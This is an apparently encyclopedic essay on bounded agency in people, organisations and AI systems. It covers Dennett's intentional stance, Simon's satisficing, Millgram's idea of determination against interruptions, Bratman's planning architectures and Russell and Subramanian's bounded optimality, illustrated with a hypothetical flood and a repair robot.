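# Bounded agency in AI systems, firms, states and militaries

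## What it means to call an agent bounded

An agent is bounded when its ability to work things out, bring things about or keep to a course of action is limited, and those limits depend partly on its surroundings. Every agent anyone has studied is bounded in this sense. Most of the theory concerns individual people. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, for instance, uses "bounded agency" to name a thesis about individuals' limited power to stay on course. Applying the phrase to firms, governments, armies and AI systems needs a separate argument, because they may not be agents at all, and if they are, they may not have the limits that people have.

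In a hypothetical flood, four agents trying to help a town are each limited in a different way. A manufacturer wants to divide its forty pumps between the hospital and the waterworks, but its engineers rank the sites by litres moved and its contracts office ranks them by penalties avoided. They have not agreed on a common measure by the time the water arrives. The national government decides to evacuate the valley, but it has no officials there, no buses, and no working line to the mayor. A company of army engineers has soldiers, sandbags and a sound plan for a levee, but it keeps answering smaller calls for help and leaves the levee half built on the second day. An AI system has to route two hundred relief lorries over roads that keep closing. It could find good routes in a day, but it has ten minutes. More computing power would help the AI system with its routing but would not help the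 government evacuate the valley.

### What counts as an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. For example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The conditions do not require a brain, so List counts animals, some robots, and collectives such as firms and states as agents. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not an agent, because a collective must be suitably organised to have beliefs and goals of its own.

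Beliefs and goals are not visible from outside. The best-known way of detecting them comes from Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which compares three methods of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as its maker intended. For example, one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock has been filled with liquid helium, however, that assumption is no longer safe, and one should return to the physical stance.

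The third method is the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what desires it ought to have and what beliefs it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In chess this seldom identifies the opponent's next move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

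*Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that this method predicts reliably and in quantity as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett considers the objection that this definition seems far too broad because it would include even a lectern. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it is rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett replies that the intentional stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

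The method starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the case requires. Its first prediction is therefore what an agent without limits would do in that position, and the real agent's limits show up as errors in that prediction. For example, someone who reasoned only from the engineers' orders and equipment would have wrongly expected them to finish the levee.

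### Whether agency is real or a useful description

Dennett takes a middle position on whether a system that passes this test really has goals or observers merely find it convenient to talk as though it did. He imagines Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle but have no notion of a belief or a purchase. They foresee the exact movements of a broker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss that any number of other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but observers can see it only by adopting the intentional stance. They are therefore free to decide whether to adopt the stance, but the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective".

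List thinks this still gives the observer too large a role. On List's realist account, meeting the three conditions makes a system an agent, and success in interpreting it as one is evidence that it meets them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares this evidence to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its holder can drive but does not give them the ability. The distinction matters for a language model that answers differently worded prompts inconsistently. A realist treats it as a largely empirical question whether any of the model's internal states function as beliefs.

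The two positions are closer in practice than their slogans, because Dennett also thinks that if a system's behavior is richly predictable, that limits what its insides can be like. A simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well as the heat of a room, so its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature at all. If it could also detect shivering occupants, had some information about geography, and had to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, its internal states would be much harder to transfer to any other task.

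*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, which involves four commitments: where the system's boundary runs, which causal variables determine whether it originates its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can look like a device whose goal is 20 degrees. Researchers who try to infer a system's reward function (the score it is supposedly trying to raise) from its behaviour face a technical version of the same problem, because a function equal to zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which considers only a system's outward behaviour, also questions whether anyone can, in principle, tell agents from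 non-agents on that basis.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof for later. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A frame in which a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock adds no new predictions, and Dennett made the same objection to treating a lectern as an agent. Abel and colleagues also suggest predictive power as one way to choose between frames.

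Their point about boundaries is harder to dismiss, and it affects how we describe an agent's limits. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. The same question arises with the missing buses in the valley. The evacuation fails whoever owns the bus company, but the shortage is a defect in the state if the company is part of the state, and part of an unhelpful environment if the company is a private firm.

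List observes that sophisticated AI systems and suitably organised collectives count as agents under both the realist account and Dennett's, so the rest of the inquiry can proceed without settling the wider dispute.

### Being an agent and being able to do much

Whether something is an agent is a separate question from how much it can do. A volcano can bury a town, but it is not an agent because it has no desires. Dennett's thermostat has, on a charitable count, about six beliefs and fewer desires, and it can act on them only by switching a boiler on and off. List (2025) allows agents to differ in how rich their agency is, how wide their range of choice is, and how much control they have over their actions.

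A failure is therefore poor evidence against agency. The botched evacuation does not show that the government has no goals of its own. Showing that would require different evidence, such as a finding that no single set of aims and beliefs helps to predict what its ministries do.

The two questions overlap in extreme cases. Dennett points out that nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, and thinks something similar happens with people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. There may be no fact about exactly what they believe. The same would be true of a firm or an AI system whose behaviour became disordered enough, and at some point it would make more sense to describe its parts than to list its limits.

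### Three places where a limit can lie

An agent can fall short because it can't work out what to do, lacks the options it needs, or doesn't follow through. In the flood, the government lacked options and the engineers failed to follow through. The manufacturer and the AI system both failed to work out what to do. The AI system didn't have enough time for a calculation it knew how to do, while the manufacturer had no agreed quantity to calculate.

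List (2025) draws a similar division for another purpose, which is to set out the conditions for free will. These are intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control. An agent has causal control if it would not act without the intention, and would act with the same intention in similar circumstances. This is close to following through. But List's example is raising an arm to vote, which takes a second, whereas building a levee takes days, and the agent has to keep its intention despite other demands during that time.

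Economists have studied the first of these limits most closely, using Herbert Simon's term for it, bounded rationality. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) criticised the idea of "economic man", who knows the alternatives, has stable preferences, and can compute which alternative ranks highest. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity of real organisms.

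The model has few parts. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to an agent, and $C$ the part of $A$ that the agent actually considers. Each action $a$ may lead to any outcome in a set $S_a$, and $V(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$. One classical rule tells the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_{s \in S_a} P_a(s)\,V(s),$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to $s$. The rule needs a value and a probability for every outcome of every action. Simon found no evidence that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity.

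In Simon's substitute, $V$ has only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The agent first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, $S'$. It then looks for an action whose possible outcomes, $S_a$, all fall inside that set ($S_a \subseteq S'$), and stops when it finds one. This is satisficing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry defines as going through the options until one meets a threshold, the agent's aspiration level. There may be no such action or several, and the procedure does not identify the best of several.

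Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This rule scores $16,000 and $25,000 equally, even though $25,000 is better. One of Simon's defenses of the rule is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Looking only for an acceptable option can also greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon tried the method on two chess positions, looking ahead eight moves for each player. The rules permit about $10^{24}$ continuations over that distance, but a search aimed only at clearly won positions examined fewer than 100.

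Many economists model bounded rationality by treating the time and effort of thinking as one more constraint, so the bounded agent is still a maximiser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon instead wanted to explain the agent's decision procedure, including how it searches, when it stops, and how it combines information. Simon's approach is more useful for working out why a particular agent failed, because two agents can make the same bad choice through different procedures and need different repairs.

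### Why a limit on deciding is not a limit on acting

Simon came to the subject through a study, in 1934 and 1935, of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture (Simon, 1978). The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims and not to be competing for territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to textbook economics, they should have compared what one more dollar would achieve in each use, but they couldn't, because no one had a measure of what either kind of spending produced. They also had different ideas of what a playground was. One pictured a green space in a grey city, and the other a place where children played with adult help.

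Both agencies could mow grass and hire supervisors. A larger budget would have given them more options but no better way to compare them. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect an organisation's goals to particular actions, they judge decisions by lesser goals that they can connect, and that their choice of lesser goals depends on their knowledge, their position and sometimes their self-interest. He later described large organisations as ways to cope with the limits of human comprehension and calculation, partly because they divide a decision among specialists. Judging by Milwaukee, the same division can leave the specialists with no shared quantity to calculate.

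The 1955 model already separates the two limits. An organism's top speed restricts $A$, the set of things it can do, while its computing capacity restricts how much of $A$ it considers and how well it compares those options. Enlarging $A$ can make the second limit more severe, because there are more options to evaluate. Simon also noticed the problem of where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, which Abel and colleagues later raised. A runner choosing a route must take their own top speed as given, just like the terrain, so part of the "environment" may lie inside the runner's body.

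The model leaves out the third limit. Once the agent has chosen $a$, one of the outcomes in $S_a$ occurs, so the model cannot represent an agent that chooses $a$, starts on it, and drifts away. The army engineers failed in this way, although they decided well and had what they needed. Millgram's thesis concerns this kind of failure.

### The phrase in the sociology of education

Sociologists of education use "bounded agency" in a different sense. Karen Evans applies it to young people, whose choices depend on their past experience, the opportunities open to them, and the futures they can imagine. Kjell Rubenson and Richard Desjardins, in *The Impact of Welfare State Regimes on Barriers to Participation* (2009), built a "Bounded Agency Model" to help explain why the barriers to adult education differ between countries. The model is based on the assumption that the type of welfare state can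 affect a person's capability to take part. The bounded agent in this literature is an individual, and the bounds come from social structure. The state widens or narrows people's choices, whereas in the flood example it was itself an agent, limited by having too few officials.

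## Bounded agency as limited power to stay on course

Simon's model of choice stops once the agent has chosen. *Bounded Agency* (Millgram, 2019) deals with what happens after that. Much recent philosophy describes an ideal agent, one that is fully an agent at every moment, and explains real people by how they fall short of it. Millgram argues that every real agent can stay on course only in some surroundings, and that philosophers should drop the ideal and study how different agents manage to do so.

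### Determination

If someone kicks a ball across a car park towards their car, a gust of wind may push it off line, children may pick it up, or a distracted driver may run over it. A person who walks to the car can lean into the wind, go round the children and catch the driver's eye, so they normally get there. Millgram calls this tendency to stay on track "determination".

The idea comes from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, who asked whether physical determinism threatens free will. For Ismael, a self-governing system can carry out a course of action despite physical noise. How it responds to its surroundings depends on its internal state, which changes rapidly and depends partly on what it was a moment earlier. Someone who knew only the surroundings could not predict the system's behaviour, and Ismael concludes that determinism does not threaten such a system. Millgram adopts the idea of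 resilience to noise but sets aside the free-will debate.

He then widens the idea of noise to include reasons. A friend of his has decided, for her sanity, to keep some time each week free of tasks. Every item on her endless to-do list comes with a convincing and often urgent reason to do it. If she couldn't resist those reasons, she would always be swamped, so part of her agency is protecting time to do nothing. Nietzsche's "sovereign individual", whose promises hold even against fate, is the extreme case.

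Millgram treats very short actions as a limiting case, so this account seems to cover List's voter, who raises an arm for a second, even though it makes agency sound like something that takes days or years. Even during a very short action, the agent has to deal with distractions and second thoughts, and a determined agent acts before the opportunity passes.

### Missions and defeaters

An agent can stay on course without pursuing a fixed goal. A goal, in Millgram's sense, is an end point, and the agent works out the steps that lead to it. But a politician who serves a party and its voters for thirty years has to change goals regularly, and sometimes principles. The politician's idea of what serving them involves also keeps changing, and the work is never finished. Millgram therefore says that an agent carries out a mission. The word recalls an older sense of "agent", still used in "secret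 agent", meaning someone sent to act on another's behalf.

Apart from wind and traffic, the threats to a mission are defeaters. Most reasons for action are defeasible, meaning that they do support the decision, but further information (a defeater) could overturn it without showing that any of them was false. The friend is right to keep a day for gardening and trail running, but then a colleague is injured and needs someone to cover a class, or a hard drive crashes. Either event would defeat her decision if she didn't handle it, and an agent is good at handling such things.

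Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, explains why this is so hard by comparing life with games. In chess, the rules and the aim of checkmate settle what can count against a move. Danger to the queen can, but the fact that castles are ugly relics of feudalism can't. Outside games, such a defeater can come from anywhere. Millgram wrote the paper in quarantine after a trip he had good reasons to take, and he had not expected epidemiology to bear on a decision about plane tickets. A defeater can also change someone's ultimate aim, whereas a chess player's aim remains checkmate for as long as they are playing chess.

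An agent can stay on course by handling a defeater or by ignoring it. The friend handles it if she finds someone else to take the class. If nobody else can take it and she goes running anyway, she also stays on course, but most people would call that selfish or stubborn. Millgram offers no rule for when an agent ought to give up a mission. Determination is therefore a poor measure of good judgement, and more of it is not always better.

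### Why the same trait helps in one place and hurts in another

Millgram extends research on bounded rationality. Earlier researchers treated shortcuts such as satisficing as feasible substitutes for a correct calculation. More recent researchers doubt that there is a correct calculation to approximate. Hardly anyone's preferences are orderly enough to yield a utility function, which is a consistent scale of value. Without one, the advice to maximise expected utility has no definite meaning. Most people are left with rules of thumb, each of which works well in some environments and badly in others.

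Millgram argues that the things that keep agents on course in some circumstances can hinder them in others. An incorruptible official gets a lot done in an open, well-run institution, but nothing in one where colleagues act only in return for bureaucratic favours. Money removes obstacles, but managing it can become an obstacle too. Good health and quick reflexes carry the hero of an adventure film to the end, but under mass conscription the fit are sent to the trenches while the sickly can carry on with their plans.

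The same holds for an agent's architecture, the internal arrangement that produces and steers its actions. Millgram discusses three kinds.

Only desires move a desire-driven agent to act, so it stalls or flails when its desires no longer apply to anything. His examples are a social climber at the French court after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy, and a peasant moved only by hunger in an economy where nobody is hungry.

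The idea of a planning agent comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Once such an agent has adopted a plan, it needs a special reason to reconsider, so a limited mind doesn't have to reopen every question. As Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency*, planning agents also have policies, which are open-ended plans for a type of case. Higher-level policies settle which considerations count as reasons and how much weight each one gets. For instance, a hiring committee might decide to give a candidate's field great weight and their rank none.

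The philosopher Candace Vogler has noticed that this design, which seems made for determination, depends on certain conditions. Planning works where other people also plan, so that their plans form a stable background, and where the planner has some resources in reserve. It does little for people living in a failed state or people so poor that a trivial expense disrupts their week.

*Segmented Agency* gives a harsher example. A Jewish philosopher in 1930s Germany has three policies that were sensible for an academic: following his doctoral supervisor's advice, not making life choices on the basis of outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of career decisions. Now his supervisor tells him not to take things so seriously, the rumours are about what happens to Jews after their arrest, and politics has taken over his life. All three policies count in favour of staying in Germany.

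A feedback-driven agent registers whether things are going well or badly, and does more of what goes well and less of what goes badly. It can pick up new goals when the old ones lapse, so it might outlast both the courtier and the planner. But it is vulnerable to anything that acts directly on the feedback signal. Nicotine or heroin feels good whatever else is happening, and an agent that does more of whatever feels good can end up caring about nothing else. According to Millgram, agents driven only by goals or plans are immune to this. People are driven by a mixture of feedback, goals and plans, which is presumably why an addict can also plan to quit.

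### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, which is not Millgram's, shows how much the match between architecture and environment can matter. Suppose a mission meets 20 independent interruptions, and the agent has to absorb all of them to finish. If it absorbs each with probability $p$, it finishes with probability $p^{20}$, which is 82% when $p$ is 0.99, 36% when $p$ is 0.95, and 12% when $p$ is 0.90. Even an agent that handles nine interruptions out of ten would therefore abandon most such missions.

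Suppose one architecture scores 0.99 in calm conditions and 0.90 in chaos, while another scores 0.95 in both. A third agent can switch between them, using the first in calm and the second in chaos.

| Agent | All 20 interruptions in calm | All 20 in chaos | 10 in calm, 10 in chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-weather specialist | 82% | 12% | 32% |
| Steady | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Switching | 82% | 36% | 54% |

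The specialist does much better than the steady agent in calm conditions and much worse in chaotic ones. Its overall performance also depends on how the chaos is spread across missions. If half of all missions were wholly calm and half wholly chaotic, the specialist would finish 47% of them, well ahead of the steady agent. If every mission were half calm and half chaotic, it would fall slightly behind.

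Real interruptions are not independent. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, describes what Bratman calls a snowball effect: acting on an intention changes the world in ways that often make it more sensible to continue. That would make later interruptions easier to withstand. But one emergency can also use up the money or patience needed for the next.

### The argument against ideal agency

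The switching agent does at least as well as the other two in every column, which suggests a reply to Millgram. If no single architecture works everywhere, perhaps the ideal agent always switches to whichever architecture the situation requires. Millgram calls such an agent polymorphic and takes the possibility seriously because people do change in this way. A middle manager looks for ways to improve a metric, while a researcher explores more tentatively. A researcher who becomes a dean has to learn to decide differently.

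Millgram's test case is Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, about a man who fits in anywhere. Zelig speaks French among Frenchmen, and in Germany he seems to speak a language he has never learned. Nobody can do that. Millgram argues that we don't understand what unlimited adaptability would be, which is a stronger claim than that it is an ideal people can only approach.

The argument starts from an ideal agent, which would stay on its mission in any environment. No single architecture makes this possible everywhere, so the agent would sometimes have to change its own in ways that neither it nor we can anticipate. But an agent stays on its mission because it has a stake in it, and that stake depends on its architecture. A goal-driven agent, for example, persists because it still has the goal. Once its goals are gone with the rest of the old architecture, something else would have to sustain its stake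 in the mission, and we have no general account of what that would be.

People in a society that persecutes outsiders conform out of fear, while people on an early kibbutz conformed out of enthusiasm for a shared ideal. If Zelig moves from one to the other and really fits in at both, his motive for fitting in has changed completely, and Millgram asks whether fitting in is still the same mission. Millgram concludes that we have no coherent idea of determination in an agent that can change endlessly, and so shouldn't use ideal agency as a reference point.

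### How well the premises hold

Millgram's opening says that his opponents' ideal agent need not always succeed, so the claim that an ideal agent would stay on course everywhere is stronger than theirs. By their standards, the courtier could be fully an agent and still lose everything to the revolution. Complete agency would imply unlimited determination only if agency consisted of determination, and Millgram says he has clarified only one part of agency, not defined it.

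He gives no proof for the claim that no architecture works everywhere, but his examples are good. Physical fitness usually helps people, but under conscription it gets them sent to the front. When a trait's effect reverses like that, no fixed amount of it can be right in both places. A mixed architecture would probably cope with more environments than any pure one, but it would still have to favour planning in some and feedback in others.

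The link between stake and mission looks weakest to an outsider. A spy might start for money, continue out of fear and finish out of conviction, all on one mission, because the people who sent the spy decide what the mission is. Millgram took the word "mission" from such cases. His argument is more persuasive when nobody sent the agent. If the friend's free day began as a way to stay sane and has become a habit she defends out of pride, there is no employer or spymaster to decide whether she is still doing the same thing.

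An idea can also be coherent even if nobody has a general account of it. Millgram admits that agents have sometimes stayed determined through a change of architecture, so the idea makes sense at least case by case. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, raises a similar objection to Millgram's earlier suggestion that actions, like games, have no single feature in common. Many proposed definitions of agency have failed, but perhaps only because nobody has found the right one yet.

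A better argument for Millgram's conclusion starts from defeaters and does not need Zelig. An agent that absorbed every interruption with probability 1, the apparent ideal in the calculation above, would never give anything up, even when it should. The friend would go running no matter what had happened to her colleague. A sensible ideal would have to absorb the right defeaters and yield to the others, but the list of possible defeaters is endless, so nobody can write out in advance which are which. There may still be an ideal, but appealing to it does little to explain why the engineers left their levee half built. This is enough to support Millgram's closing advice that philosophers proceed like old-time botanists, examining one type of bounded agent and then another.

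### The case for starting from an ideal

Constitutivists begin with an ideal of agency because they hold that certain standards are part of what it is to be an agent, so anyone who acts is already subject to them. Walden summarises three versions of this view. Christine Korsgaard holds that agency requires following two principles from Kant: to take the necessary means to one's ends, and to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. David Velleman holds that it requires aiming to understand oneself, and Paul Katsafanas that it requires arranging one's activities so as to keep overcoming challenges.

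On views like these, we can understand defective agency only by comparing it with full agency. The engineers meant to build a levee and didn't do what building one required. Korsgaard can say that having that end committed them to a principle, which they then broke. Millgram would explain that a habit of answering every call served them well in an ordinary week but badly in a flood. His explanation may be more useful to whoever trains the next company, but it leaves out why the engineers should have done otherwise.

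Constitutivists also claim that nobody can opt out of these standards, because anyone who asks how to live is already deciding what to do and is therefore already an agent. Critics reply that this argument uses "agency" in two senses. The kind nobody can escape requires very little, perhaps only doing things for reasons, while the kind that yields Korsgaard's or Velleman's standards requires more and looks optional. Walden points out that critics have to show this flaw in each constitutivist argument separately, so a better argument might avoid it.

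Millgram has a more general objection, which Walden quotes from a 2010 essay. Millgram compares theories of action to programming styles, because each describes a way of controlling a process. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and Millgram thinks it would be crazy for them to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Philosophers, on this view, should likewise ask what control structures people can design and what benefits those structures bring. Walden agrees that this undermines traditional constitutivism, but thinks that agency, like art, still has a nature, though one that is always open to dispute. Walden thinks some version of the constitutivist programme could be built on that.

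### What Bratman can say in reply

The argument against ideals is hard to apply to Bratman, because he offers planning as one model of agency and allows that there could be others. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, acknowledges that for Bratman something can be an agent without being a planning agent. Bratman could therefore accept that planning fails in a failed state and treat this as a fact about one kind of agent.

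He can also say that planners are less rigid than the examples suggest. In passages that Makowski quotes, Bratman describes a plan's stability as a matter of habit. Some people reconsider as soon as things differ slightly from what they expected, while others do so only after something like an earthquake. Bratman knowingly leaves out cases in which someone drops a plan without reconsidering it, such as forgetting about tonight's bridge game when an earthquake starts.

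Makowski thinks these cases are common enough to need a norm of their own, which he calls plasticity. A plastic planner deliberately leaves the means open and keeps alternatives ready. For example, someone planning a holiday in Japan hears that a tsunami has flooded the area and goes to Singapore instead, because Japan was only one part of a larger plan to see Asia. This norm is an improvement and would help with many ordinary disruptions, but it works only if a larger plan survives the shock. The philosopher in 1930s Germany had built his larger plans around the academic life that was collapsing.

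Bratman has answered that example by insisting that some stable, plan-like intention must guide even a radical break, according to Brent's (2018) review of *Rational and Social Agency*, a collection of essays on Bratman's work. Without such an intention, a person who moved from one way of life to another and did well would merely have been lucky. If Bratman is right, the same intention could also solve the puzzle about Zelig, since it would persist while everything else changed. But it is hard to make the intention general enough to survive and still specific enough to be useful. "Do whatever it takes to live well" would survive almost anything, but it would not have helped the philosopher decide whether to leave.

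Millgram suggests that signals such as boredom and frustration can guide people out of one way of life and into another. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Rational and Social Agency* objects that not every unexplained reaction to one's surroundings can count as governing oneself. It proposes a middle case, in which a person might break with the past because they judge that they have been getting it wrong and that a different approach would be better. This seems the most plausible account of the philosopher's escape, because it needs no policy adopted in advance but still distinguishes his decision from panic. Brent objects instead that Bratman's reply leaves untouched a deeper assumption, that a person is a connected series of mental states. Someone who can discard so many of those states at once may be something more than the series.

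Planners face another problem even in calm conditions. Those with limited minds do well to have a policy of not reconsidering their plans, but on a particular occasion reconsidering might obviously lead to a better choice, and sticking to the plan then looks like worshipping it. Bratman answers that people have a reason to keep to the plan each time because they care about governing their own lives and do so partly by planning. Millgram doubts that this covers enough cases. A battalion commander who acts on orders may have little say over his own life, but if he fails to plan consistently, he goes wrong in the same way as anyone else.

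### What it would take to extend the idea

In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram mentions states only to explain persons and makes no claim about how states act. Korsgaard had likened a person's architecture to a political constitution, and Millgram adds that France is on its fifth republic, that some of these changes of constitution were inevitable, and that the same goes for people. Organisations appear as settings in which officials do or don't get things done. Machines appear mainly in a footnote on Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which follow instructions subject to constraints that nothing can override. Millgram counts this as another architecture, but he doesn't say what environment would defeat it.

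Calling a firm, a state, an army or an AI system a bounded agent in this sense requires identifying a mission that belongs to the system itself. A collective's mission can't simply be whatever its members want. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review, the philosopher Scott Shapiro points out that an employee may intentionally do their part without caring whether the firm achieves its goal. A firm's mission could therefore differ from anything its staff are committed to, but then something other than their commitment has to keep the firm on course. The mission also isn't always what the most durable part of the organisation wants. Millgram remarks in *Segmented Agency* that police forces hold states together, yet what the police endorse is not necessarily what the state endorses.

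A mission that comes from someone else can still count, however. Secret agents and battalion commanders get theirs that way, so an army or an AI system isn't disqualified just because it acts on instructions. But Korsgaard, the same review reports, objects to purely causal accounts of action because, on those accounts, nothing would be wrong with an intention that a neuroscientist had implanted. By that standard, a system that merely carried out a goal someone had installed would not be acting on its own behalf, however persistently it did so.

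Persistence alone is also weak evidence of agency. Luca Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), notes that an agent pursuing a goal tries to get round obstacles and stops once it has reached the goal, and he warns against counting physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium as agents. A government programme that continues because nobody has the authority to cancel it resembles such a system more than it resembles an agent. A change of method when something gets in the way is better evidence. Determination in Millgram's sense includes absorbing reasons, so it would also help to see the system consider a good argument for stopping and respond to it.

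The extension also needs an account of the system's architecture and of where it breaks down. One would want to show that the same arrangement keeps the system on course in one setting and throws it off in another. A record of failures is not enough, because a system can also fail by choosing badly or by lacking the means. Ferrero observes that theories which explain agency by the causal workings of a psychology can in principle accommodate artificial agents whose inner organisation is complex enough. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, also defines an agent by its internal architecture.

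Millgram's claim that follow-through depends on surroundings is easier to extend to firms and AI systems than his argument against ideal agency. The claim requires only a mission, some interruptions and a way of telling whether the system absorbed them, and people can observe all of these in both. The argument against ideal agency also requires something that amounts to caring about the mission, because Zelig is a puzzle only in that his reasons for caring have changed. If a system has a mission but nothing that amounts to caring about it, that puzzle doesn't arise, and its designers could coherently aim to make it stay on course in any surroundings.

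## Limits of computation and memory

An agent that keeps to its mission still has to work out its next step before the situation changes. Philosophers and computer scientists have modelled this limit by treating different resources as scarce: time to deliberate, the speed and size of a machine, the number of internal states, or the information needed to depart from a habit. The choice matters because only some of these models compare the agent with an ideal reasoner.

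### Plans as a way of saving time

The longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that two research traditions had mostly ignored this. Decision theorists assumed the agent already had a list of options to weigh, and researchers who wrote planning programs assumed the world would not change while the program ran. The paper sketches an architecture, meant for robots as well as people, in which an agent's existing plans reduce the thinking it still has to do.

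Plans reduce deliberation partly by setting specific problems. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to choose between the library and the bookshop, and needn't consider everything else they could do with the day. Plans also rule options out. A "compatibility filter" discards any option that conflicts with what the agent already intends, so the agent deliberates only about the rest. This saves time only if filtering takes much less computation than deliberating, so the filter might check little more than whether two activities overlap. Such a crude filter will sometimes block a compatible option or let through an incompatible one.

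An agent that never reconsidered its plans would ignore emergencies. The architecture therefore includes a "filter override", which lets certain kinds of problem or opportunity through even when they conflict with a plan. The agent then weighs the new option against the old intention. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it keeps to its plan.

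"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank display, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is much easier than replacing a tube. If the old tube is instead repairable, comparing repair with replacement is complicated. Even if repair turns out to be slightly better, Rosie would have done more by fitting the new tube and moving on to the next job. Rosie might also find a spare tube in the room that is slightly better than the one it brought. Ignoring the spare is a mistake if the comparison would have been quick, but not if it would have displaced important work. A well-designed agent will therefore sometimes do something worse than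 an alternative it knows about.

Ideally, the override would trigger only when reconsidering was worth the time. Bratman and colleagues say no architecture can guarantee this. A robot that reconsidered only when the new option deserved to win would need the result of the deliberation in advance, so it might as well adopt the option without deliberating. A designer can only trade needless reconsideration against missed opportunities, and the right balance depends on the work. Rosie should readily consider alternatives to replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, but if two tubes are nearly the same, it should fit whichever it brought. The army engineers in the flood had an override that any call for help could trigger, which is too sensitive for a job that takes days.

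### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality defines exactly what the best setting would be. Russell and Subramanian define it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* after rejecting three other standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the right action when it started thinking, but in chess that might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent picks the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but picking it also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

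The definition needs a little notation. An agent function $f$ gives an action for everything the agent might have perceived so far. $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ is the score that $f$ can expect across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, each with a known probability. Perfect rationality is then

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

which means the function with the highest expected score among all possible functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. Now let $M$ be a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that run on it, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the expected score of program $l$ on that machine. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program $l^*$ that scores at least as well as anything else the machine could run:

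$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \text{ in } \mathcal{L}_M.$$

A program's score depends on what happens while it is still running, so a chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose excellent moves but lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected result under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

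In an example from Russell and Subramanian, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is 8 seconds away, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure would take 3.5 seconds and have an expected value of about 0.46, against 0.38 for the middle one. The best program for the same task therefore depends on the machine.

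Finding the best program is hard in all but very simple settings. Russell and Subramanian therefore add a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. They also show how to build a single program that meets the standard whatever the pattern of deadlines. They give the example of a simulated mail-sorting plant, where the machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. On a machine four times as fast, the program was quicker and more accurate than programs tailored to each arrival rate.

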